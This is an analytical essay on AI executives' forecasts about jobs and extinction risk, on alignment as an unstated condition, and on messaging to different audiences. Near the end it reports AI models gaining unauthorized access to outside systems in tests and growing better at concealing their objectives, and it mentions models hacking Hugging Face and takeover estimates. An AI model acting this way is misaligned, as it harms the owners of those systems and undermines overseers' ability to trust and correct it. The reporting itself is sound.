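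A growing profession can still cut some kinds of job. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), a study of 41 countries, splits AI's effect on a firm's demand for labor into the effect of the whole firm becoming more productive and the change in the tasks left for each type of worker. A law firm could therefore win more clients and take on more partners while it stopped hiring the first-year associates who used to review documents. Dimon made a similar concession about earlier technologies, saying that life gets better in general, but not always for a town that loses its factory. His model for helping such people was the American aid program for workers displaced by trade with Mexico and Canada, which he admitted had not worked.

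The argument gets weaker as AI comes close to doing an entire job. If AI does 99% of the work, one person can do the work of a hundred, and demand would have to rise a hundredfold to keep everyone employed. If AI does all of the work, extra demand creates no work for people. McCrory answers that Claude doesn't systematically handle every task of any occupation in O*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of jobs and their tasks. That was true in July 2026, but an AI "more capable than everyone" could presumably do the missing tasks too, except those where the customer wants a human. Amodei's reassurance of May 2026 therefore won't hold for long if his forecast of January 2026 is correct.

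It also needs time, because new customers have to appear and workers have to retrain, and neither happens as fast as software changes. Adoption lag, the delay between a technology being able to do something and the economy using it to do so, has helped in the past. Lichtenberg gives the example of the cash machine, which didn't eliminate bank tellers when it arrived but was followed by a sharp fall in their numbers over two decades. Altman used himself as an example in August, saying that although he has Codex, which could deal with much of his email and to-do list, he still does them more or less as he did 20 years ago.

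Faster AI adoption removes jobs sooner and leaves less time for the Jevons effect to bring in new customers. Amodei's caveat about the pace of AI therefore seriously undermines his more hopeful theory.

### What the statistics show

The national figures show little sign of mass displacement among office workers. Unemployment stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026, and was 2.6% in October among people aged 25 and over with a degree. Employment in professional and business services had risen by 269,000 in a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output per hour grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic. McCrory estimates that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025.

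The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it can stay low even when hiring is weak. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and that the rate fell only because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, even 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Building AI also creates jobs for now. Goldman Sachs estimates that data-center construction alone has added 200,000 since 2022. Those jobs could disappear when construction ends.

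The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, used the government's monthly household survey to look for subtler signs that AI was displacing workers. It checked whether the mix of occupations was shifting unusually fast and whether people from jobs exposed to AI were staying unemployed for longer. It found no significant change in either between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and March 2026. In a survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February, nearly 90% of the executives surveyed in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia said that AI had had no effect on employment at their companies over three years.

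Young workers do seem to be faring worse in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks individual workers of different ages using monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations had fallen by 16% relative to their less exposed peers, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls were mostly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helps people do them.

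The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extended the data to June 2026. On a simpler measure that doesn't adjust for firm-level effects, the gap in young people's employment between exposed and less exposed jobs had widened from about 15% in July 2025 to 19%. A 19% gap could arise if their employment rose by 5% in the less exposed jobs and fell by 15% in the exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that AI had put 19% of young people out of work. Huxiu reports that the main cause was reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and that the study found no widespread displacement across the economy.

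The economists do not attribute the whole gap to AI. It narrows when they account for education, and part of it began to develop before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. After they improved how they prepared the data, the results became more sensitive to how they accounted for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found nothing so alarming in newer data. They looked at June, July and August 2026, because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree.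 Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many young people worked in exposed occupations, while Fairlie and Wu measured how many graduates were unemployed. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a café instead, employment in exposed occupations is lower but unemployment is unchanged, even though she has lost out.

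Workers' own reports have a similar gap, because nobody can report losing a job that an employer never advertised. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% (fewer than 40 people) said yes, and three times as many said AI had helped them to a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

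### Fast AI and slow employers

The simplest way to reconcile the forecasts is Altman's point that inertia can make employment change slowly even while AI's abilities improve quickly. Altman could then be right about daily life and Amodei about the technology. This fits the record so far, since AI has improved a great deal in 2026 and the unemployment rate is lower than it was in the spring.

Amodei already allowed for cautious companies when he forecast unemployment of 10–20% within five years, so he can't cite their caution if unemployment is still low in 2031. If companies take much longer to adopt AI than he assumed, he will have been wrong about jobs even if he was right about AI. If they don't, Altman's smoother transition will last only a few more years. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, expects something in between. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge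 workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she predicts a "messy middle", a long and hard period between today's mostly intact labor market and whatever comes after.

AI may shorten the lag. Companies have adopted new technology slowly partly because people had to choose it, learn it and rearrange their work around it. An agent that uses a computer the way a remote worker does can fit into existing arrangements, and it could do much of the learning. Altman said in August that AI's usefulness to him was limited less by its intelligence than by how little information it had about his circumstances. He hoped for an agent that could process tens of thousands of pages about them in seconds. A new employee would need months to learn that much about a company and might never manage it.

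Amodei's second reason to expect a shorter lag, according to Ojha, is that start-ups will help hesitant companies adopt AI, and replace them if that fails. A firm built around agents from the start has no old habits to change, but it still needs customers, and some of the inertia that surprised Altman came from customers. Some other delays would remain too, because an agent can't make an existing contract expire sooner or take legal responsibility for a bridge.

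So agents will probably shorten the lag without eliminating it, but no one knows by how much. Losing 10 million jobs over ten years would mean losing about 83,000 a month, while losing them over two years would mean losing more than 400,000 a month. US employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month in the year before October 2026. Retraining and new kinds of work might keep up with the slower loss but are unlikely to keep up with the faster one.

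A long lag could make the eventual change more abrupt. While employers hold back, the gap between what AI can do and what they use it for grows, and competition could then force many of them to close it at the same time. Axios described Amodei and others as fearing roughly this sequence, in which business leaders notice the savings almost overnight, stop opening new posts and filling vacancies, and then replace the people they have.

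### Fewer first jobs

The Stanford economists' findings suggest another way the forecasts could be compatible. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, people who already have jobs will notice very little. A company that used to hire five graduates might hire three. Nobody would be dismissed and no newspaper would report it, but everyone graduating that year would find it harder to start a career.

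In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% were worried about their own job, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Because the majority expect AI to threaten other people's jobs rather than their own, a transition can feel manageable to most of the country even if it goes badly for young computer science graduates.

But there are too few young people to account for Amodei's forecast. The US has roughly 17 million people aged 22 to 25, and some of them are still studying. More than half would have to become unemployed to raise the national rate to 10%, and even if all of them did, it would not reach 20%. The effect so far is much smaller, and AI may not have caused all of it. A fall in hiring can reconcile Altman's gentle transition with today's data, but it can't reconcile that transition with unemployment on the scale Amodei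 described.

It isn't yet clear from the data whether the effect on beginners is limited or the start of a larger one. In the sequence Axios described, a hiring freeze comes before the layoffs, so the two would look the same at this stage. A fall in employment among workers in their thirties and forties in the same occupations would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's forecast. The Stanford economists looked for a comparable gap among experienced workers and didn't find one.

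Huxiu points out that AI is taking over the searching, first drafts and spreadsheets on which new employees used to develop their judgment. A firm that hires three graduates instead of five saves money now, but in ten years it may have too few experienced people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes, the part of the work McCrory expects people to keep.

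## Expecting a good outcome while signing a warning of extinction

The one warning that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed is about extinction. Extinction is permanent, whereas a country can recover from mass unemployment, as the United States did after 1933 and after 2009. Signing the warning did not commit them to expecting extinction, and how much they agreed to depends on its exact wording.

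### What the signers agreed to

The Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ends with the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the Center explains that people find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts share that concern. Because the statement is so short, people can sign it even if they agree on little else.

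Besides the three chief executives and Suleyman, the signers included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and two co-founders of Musk's xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The names at the top of its list don't include Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Sundar Pichai of Google, though they do include senior people from their companies. Musk had been warning about AI for years, so a missing signature is not good evidence that someone is unworried.

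A signer endorses a policy priority. The sentence contains no probability, date or speed of takeoff, no explanation of how AI might kill everyone, and no call to stop building it. The Center's headline went further by putting the risk "on scale with nuclear war", which compares the sizes of the two risks and not only the attention they deserve.

Signing the warning makes sense only if the signer thinks that the chance of extinction is more than negligible and that people can reduce it. The chance needn't be large. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

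### Altman's earlier warnings

Altman had been much blunter in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He argued that the AI wouldn't have to be malicious to do so, because it could use up resources people need while pursuing an unrelated goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He also wrote that surviving its development "may not be possible".

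In the second part of the post, he asked governments to regulate the work and wrote that a good outcome was possible but not the default. He also thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei).

Altman was already unsure in 2015 whether the change would be sudden. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people would barely notice it. He seems to have regarded speed and danger as partly separate questions, since he raised the gradual possibility in a post about why people should be afraid.

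That June, at a conference held by Airbnb, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). Shin (2023) thought the remark was at least partly a joke, and it does sound like one. If he meant it literally, he put the probability of the end of the world above 50%, and must have changed his mind before writing *The Gentle Singularity*. He also said at the conference that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, which is better evidence of how seriously he took the danger.

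Altman's best-known warning dates from 12 January 2023, four months before he signed the statement. At a venture-capital event in San Francisco, he said the good case was so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it", and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, took this to mean that Altman considered the future a toss-up, but Altman had described the two cases without saying how likely either was. In the same conversation, he predicted that the transition to AGI would be much more gradual than people think.

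### The published probabilities

Amodei has been more willing than Altman to give numbers. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023), "My guess is that things will go really well," but put the risk that they would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". His answer combines a central forecast, the outcome he thought most likely, with a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

By September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). These add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a mediocre future, so he was presumably speaking loosely. A year later, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) still gave Amodei's range as 10% to 25%.

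The numbers are hard to compare because people are estimating different things. The interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, but he estimated the chance of things going badly, which is broader. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

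When a reporter stopped Altman on Capitol Hill in July 2026, he said the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low" but refused to give even a range. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports him as saying that anyone who could give an exact number must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that in September, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, he called a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable and insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. His own estimate for this decade must therefore be below 10%, but it could be 5% or 0.01%.

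The figure Altman rejected, a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, seems to combine two other people's statements. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance above 10% "within the next decade", which most naturally means by about 2036, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Altman could call 10% by 2030 unacceptable and still agree with Hubinger about the longer period.

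Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also gives Hubinger's estimate a 2030 deadline. Her main objection is that no data support it, and that putting a number on a wild claim makes it sound scientific. She is right that these estimates are not statistics, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. They are degrees of belief, and 10% is best read as "a serious chance" and nothing more precise. But Altman's "very low" isn't supported by any more data, and people who refuse to use numbers still have to decide how much risk to accept.

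Other prominent figures have also described a good outcome as likely and a terrible one as possible. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, but said in July 2025 that "most likely it'll be good". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who also signed the statement, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Axios article gives no figure for Hassabis, but TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that he has asked for safeguards before AGI arrives.

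### When "probably" stays true and the risk doubles

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transition has a 75% chance of being manageable, a 15% chance of being very rough but survivable, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The transition would then probably be manageable, but preventing extinction would still be an obvious priority, because a 10% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. So Altman could have signed the statement in 2023 and written his essay in 2025 without changing his mind.

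His wording also helps him a little. He predicted how "living through it" would feel, which strictly speaking applies only to people who survive. The sentence could be true of every future in which people survive, whether such futures are many or few.

This defence works well if the risk stays the same, but less well if the risk depends on how fast AI improves itself, as many of the warnings assume. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if self-improvement is fast and 5% otherwise (these numbers are invented too). If fast self-improvement has a 20% chance, the total risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. If new evidence raises that chance to 60%, the total risk becomes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%.

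| Chance of fast self-improvement | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% |

Some of the futures in the last column would be rough, but even if we subtract the 15% from the first example, a manageable transition is more likely than not in every row. "Probably manageable" is therefore true whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 30%. Someone who hears only that phrase can't tell which, and a government would need to know when deciding how strictly to regulate AI.

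Altman's expectations seem to have moved down this table. He has said that the takeoff will be faster than he originally thought, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is some evidence for that view. If fast self-improvement is more dangerous, his estimate of the risk should have risen too. But his 2025 sentence might still be correct without any changes.

Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff is the standard one, has given a real conditional estimate. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In a lecture that November, he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover", according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. His estimate depends on how recklessly companies build AI, and a takeover might leave survivors, so his 50% can't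 simply replace the 30% above. But it does suggest that 30% is not outlandish.

Christiano also said there was "maybe" a "20 percent" chance that, within a year, his listeners would be unable to live normally because misaligned AI had killed them, enslaved them or harmed them as collateral damage. Somebody who agreed with him could truthfully say that the coming year would probably be manageable, but hardly anyone who later learned of the 20% would feel that the speaker had been honest with them.

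Pichai has offered an argument that could justify the reassurance. Axios reported that he conceded on a 2025 podcast that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but was optimistic because the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. In the example, people who saw fast self-improvement coming would take precautions, and the 30% would fall. Something like this may well happen, and the alarm of September 2026 is some evidence for it. But people rally only if they know the risk has risen, and they can't learn that from a forecast worded the same at 10% and at 20%.

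### The condition in *The Gentle Singularity*

Altman opens the paragraph after his prediction with "serious challenges". "We do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally," he writes. He then sets out a plan that begins with solving alignment, for which he wants a robust guarantee, and he ends the essay with only a wish.

The prediction could be an overall forecast that already allows for the chance that alignment fails, or it could describe only the world in which alignment succeeds. To use invented numbers again, suppose the transition has a 90% chance of being manageable if developers solve alignment in time and a 10% chance if they don't. If they have a 70% chance of solving it, the overall chance of a manageable transition is 66%. If they have a 30% chance, the overall chance is 34%, so "probably" is false as an overall forecast but still true of the world in which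 they succeed.

On these numbers, Altman can mean the sentence as an overall forecast only if he thinks alignment is more likely than not to be solved in time. He may well think so. He writes in the essay that most of the path ahead "is now lit", and in September 2026 he said in an Axios interview that "it has all gone quite well so far" (Allen, 2026). He said that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable, but that the tools for meeting it improve too. He also said that progress on alignment and safety would probably set the pace from then on, which suggests that he no longer expected alignment to be solved before companies needed it.

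People who work on alignment are less confident. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it before making alignment more robust.

Mowshowitz complains that the essay ignores the technical side of the problem, and asks how Altman proposes to solve it. Altman's only example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term interests. Mowshowitz answers that engineers already know how to make feeds serve their users better, and that everyone knows why companies don't do it. The general problem is vastly harder. He quotes the AI forecaster Eli Lifland, who worries that developers won't be able to reliably give a superintelligence any goal, short-term or long-term.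 Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, thought Altman had chosen the right target but was "wildly optimistic". The essay includes the condition, but a reader who knew nothing else about alignment would underestimate how hard it is to meet.

Altman left the condition out of the prediction itself, which could mislead people. His best defence is that everyone talks this way. A doctor who tells a patient "you'll be walking in six weeks" assumes that the patient will do the exercises. Altman also stated his condition one paragraph later, and he had already signed a public warning about what could happen if it wasn't met. People drop conditions from warnings too, as they often do when they quote Amodei's from January 2026.

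The best answer to this defence is that the doctor can leave the exercises out of the prediction because they are routine and the patient can do them, whereas nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence and the public can't do it for itself. Altman is more like a surgeon who predicts an easy recovery from an operation that no surgeon has performed. Most of the uncertainty is in the operation, so a prediction that covers only the recovery leaves out what the patient most needs to know. It also matters that Altman's own company is one of those that would have to do the aligning.

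The objection is stronger, at least for the sentence as most people see it, quoted without the paragraph that follows. It has less force for someone who reads the whole essay carefully, and nothing in the essay shows that Altman meant to hide the condition. But he could easily have put "if we solve alignment" in front of his prediction. By December 2026 he was adding a similar condition himself, saying that the change would feel like the Renaissance if all went well.

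## Whether the message changes with the audience

Altman's prediction in his 2025 essay depended on solving alignment, but people who saw only the famous sentence did not learn this. A harsher explanation for gaps like this is that AI executives choose what to stress according to who is listening. On this view, they warn senators when they want a certain kind of law, promise growth to investors and productivity to customers, and tell the public that life will go on much as before. They can do this without saying anything false, by leaving out whatever would make each audience less cooperative.

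### The charge at its strongest

When Amodei gave his interview about job losses in May 2025, Axios wrote that other leading AI executives had privately told its reporters that they shared his fear. Amodei accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming, and said that the makers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest". If Axios is right, several executives expected painful job losses and told reporters but not workers. Axios didn't name the executives, so readers can't compare what they said privately with what they said in public.

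The timing of some public statements also looks bad. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023 and told it in 2025 that prior approval would be a disaster. He and Amodei both sounded calmer about jobs in the spring of 2026, as their companies prepared to sell shares. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* quotes the podcast host Steve Dowling, who thought the warnings about job losses were "part fundraising" and probably a little ego.

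A fair test compares what one speaker told two audiences within a short time, so that any difference can't be explained by two people disagreeing or one person changing their mind. It also has to account for the questions each audience asked, since a speaker will talk about jobs when a senator asks about them.

### Altman and the senators

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, whose members worried about repeating their failure to regulate social media. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a certain level of capability. He also said that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks" and that the jobs of the future would be much better than today's.

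The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, then read Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Blumenthal let Altman answer again, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that the technology could "go quite wrong".

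Two weeks later Altman signed the statement on extinction. His testimony and that statement are the closest comparison in his record, and they partly support the charge, because his answer to the senators was much vaguer than the sentence he signed and he needed prompting to give it. But he wasn't hiding his view from them, since Blumenthal had just quoted it and Altman didn't disown it.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking European regulation. Altman said that Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script, and told a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis. "I don't want to live in Europe either," he added. His spoken opening contained no warning, and he left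 OpenAI's mission and what it means by AGI to his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025).

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture. When Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, Altman called it "disastrous". Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI. Three said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

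A license that a company must get before releasing a model is a form of prior approval, so Altman had reversed himself, even if Cruz's "heavy-handed" made the idea easier to reject. He gave a reason when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said no, "some policy is good", but he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He may simply have changed his mind in two years, but his new opinion suited the party that had just taken power. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes a comparison of the two hearings by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, along with the guess that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

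Altman's attic story is better evidence of adapting to an audience than his answer about regulation is. He chose to tell it because of what the chairman had just said. About a month later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he told general readers that there were serious challenges and that developers had to solve the safety problem. So in 2025 he gave the public more of a warning than he gave the senators in his opening remarks.

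| Date | Audience | Altman's message | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Venture investors | The worst case is "lights-out for all of us", but the transition will be gradual | Bove |
| 16 May 2023 | Senators | Consider licensing powerful models; AI could "go quite wrong"; future jobs will be better | Hendrix |
| 30 May 2023 | The public, with AI researchers as fellow signers | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Center for AI Safety |
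| 8 May 2025 | Senators | Prior approval would be "disastrous", but some policy is good | Lima-Strong |
| June 2025 | General readers | The transition will probably be manageable; whole classes of jobs will go | *The Gentle Singularity* |
| 26 May 2026 | The head of a large bank | He was "pretty wrong" about jobs, but the risk remains | Rogelberg |
| August 2026 | Podcast listeners | He overestimated how quickly AI would change business | Huxiu |
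| 30 November 2026 | The public and other AI companies | There should be limits on how smart AI becomes | Landymore |
| December 2026 | A venture-capital firm's podcast | "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" | Stanciuc |

Altman's record doesn't fit the usual charge that executives frighten the public and reassure investors. He made his grimmest remark, about "lights-out", to venture investors, and he wondered on a venture firm's podcast how anybody would live through the singularity. He said that only days after his public call for limits, so in late 2026 he was giving both audiences much the same message.

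Senators seem to have influenced Sam Altman's message more than other audiences did. He proposed licensing when they wanted to restrain AI, and talked about American ingenuity when they wanted to win the AI race. His optimism about jobs changed much less. He told the 2023 Senate hearing that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs" and that better ones would replace them, and he has said much the same since.

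### Amodei's two kinds of audience

Amodei addressed two audiences on the same day in May 2025. He spent the day onstage promoting what Claude could do, including writing code, and then told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Axios called this an irony, and Amodei acknowledged the contradiction. But both messages rest on the belief that Claude will soon be able to do much of an office worker's job, which appeals to buyers who want to save money and worries junior employees who could be replaced.

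The last row of his table comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes it at length. The prospectus is a company document rather than a personal statement, though the founders wrote a letter for it.

| Date | Audience | Amodei's message | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | General readers | AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
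| May 2025, daytime | The audience for a product launch | Claude is extremely capable | Axios |
| May 2025, same day | Government and the public | Unemployment could reach 10–20%; stop "sugar-coating" | Axios |
| January 2026 | General readers | Humanity faces a passage "both turbulent and inevitable" | Amodei |
| 5 May 2026 | Finance executives, beside Jamie Dimon | People will do the last 10% of each job and produce ten times as much; "big disruption" is possible | Lichtenberg |
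| June 2026 | Readers interested in policy | There is "a decent possibility" of lasting job losses | *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| September 2026 | The public and other AI companies | A swarm of agents could soon take over the internet; companies should slow down | *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| October 2026 | Investors | AI will transform every sector; people inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns about existential risk | ABC News |

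Amodei's two statements on this subject came about a month apart, in May and June 2026. He led with the hopeful theory when addressing people whose firms might buy Claude, and with the warning when addressing people who might write laws. Each audience could still have learned the other view, because he mentioned disruption on the stage in New York and discussed the hopeful theory in a footnote to the essay. This is a mild and common form of selective emphasis.

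Neither table has a good example of what the two men tell fellow researchers. They have most of those conversations inside their own companies, where outsiders can't hear them. This is a serious gap, because researchers are the audience least likely to be misled and the one an executive has most reason to be frank with.

### One week in May 2026

In the last week of May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference on the ethics of AI that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor "at very large scale". The same week, Altman told Matt Comyn of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he was delighted to have been wrong about entry-level jobs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* presented the two men as members of opposing camps.

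The audiences may have influenced what Olah and Altman said. A church conference on ethics invites reflection on who could be hurt, while a banker wants to know what to do with his staff. But the two men work at competing companies, so the simplest explanation is that they disagreed. Comparing Olah with Amodei is more telling because both work at Anthropic. Amodei had offered financiers his hopeful theory three weeks before Olah spoke, so the company evidently hadn't told everyone to be reassuring about jobs.

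On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the US. In the days before that filing, a co-founder had publicly warned about mass displacement from the Vatican. This timing makes it less likely that the company wanted its leaders to sound soothing before it went public.

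### What Anthropic told its investors

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question in September of how lawyers would word a warning that their client might end civilization. In a warning made public on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". AFP's *Anthropic warns of 'existential' AI risks in IPO filing* (2026) had reported the existential warning a month earlier, so Anthropic didn't add it at the last minute.

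The risk section fills 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But length alone means little. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

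Companies include gloomy warnings when they sell shares because leaving out a risk is legally much more dangerous than warning of something that never happens, which almost never gets a company into trouble. A company selling shares to the American public must describe the main risks of the investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if the company's filing contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can be liable too.

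A company therefore gains by including a warning whenever pL > c, where p is the chance that the harm occurs and investors successfully sue over the omission, L is what they would win, and c is how much the warning reduces the money the company raises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is $50 billion and p is one in a thousand. Omitting the warning then has an expected cost of $50 million, so even a company that thought the danger very remote would include the warning if doing so cost less than $50 million.

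The existential warning probably did little to put investors off Anthropic. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Investors can sell their shares if a company's product fails, but they can do little to protect a portfolio against human extinction.

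The legal value of the sentence about extinction must come from smaller disasters and from Amodei's earlier statements, since nobody could sue after extinction. He had put the chance of things going very badly at up to 25%. If Anthropic had left the subject out, shareholders' lawyers could have cited that estimate in court to argue that the company told the public but not its investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the company lists its own public statements about AI's dangers as a risk because they "may be used against us in litigation".

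Anthropic's sentence also claims less than the headlines suggested. It legally commits the company only to the claim that people have raised concerns, which would be true even if none of its directors shared them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. If he is right, investors got a milder message than readers of Amodei's essays did. That would be evidence of selective emphasis, but in the opposite direction from what most headlines implied.

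Other passages are better evidence of what Anthropic believes, because it states them as facts about its own products. It says that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and it calls its safeguards "incomplete". Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed four models' unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company expects its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic presumably believes these statements, since they are embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety and would be a legal problem if they were false.

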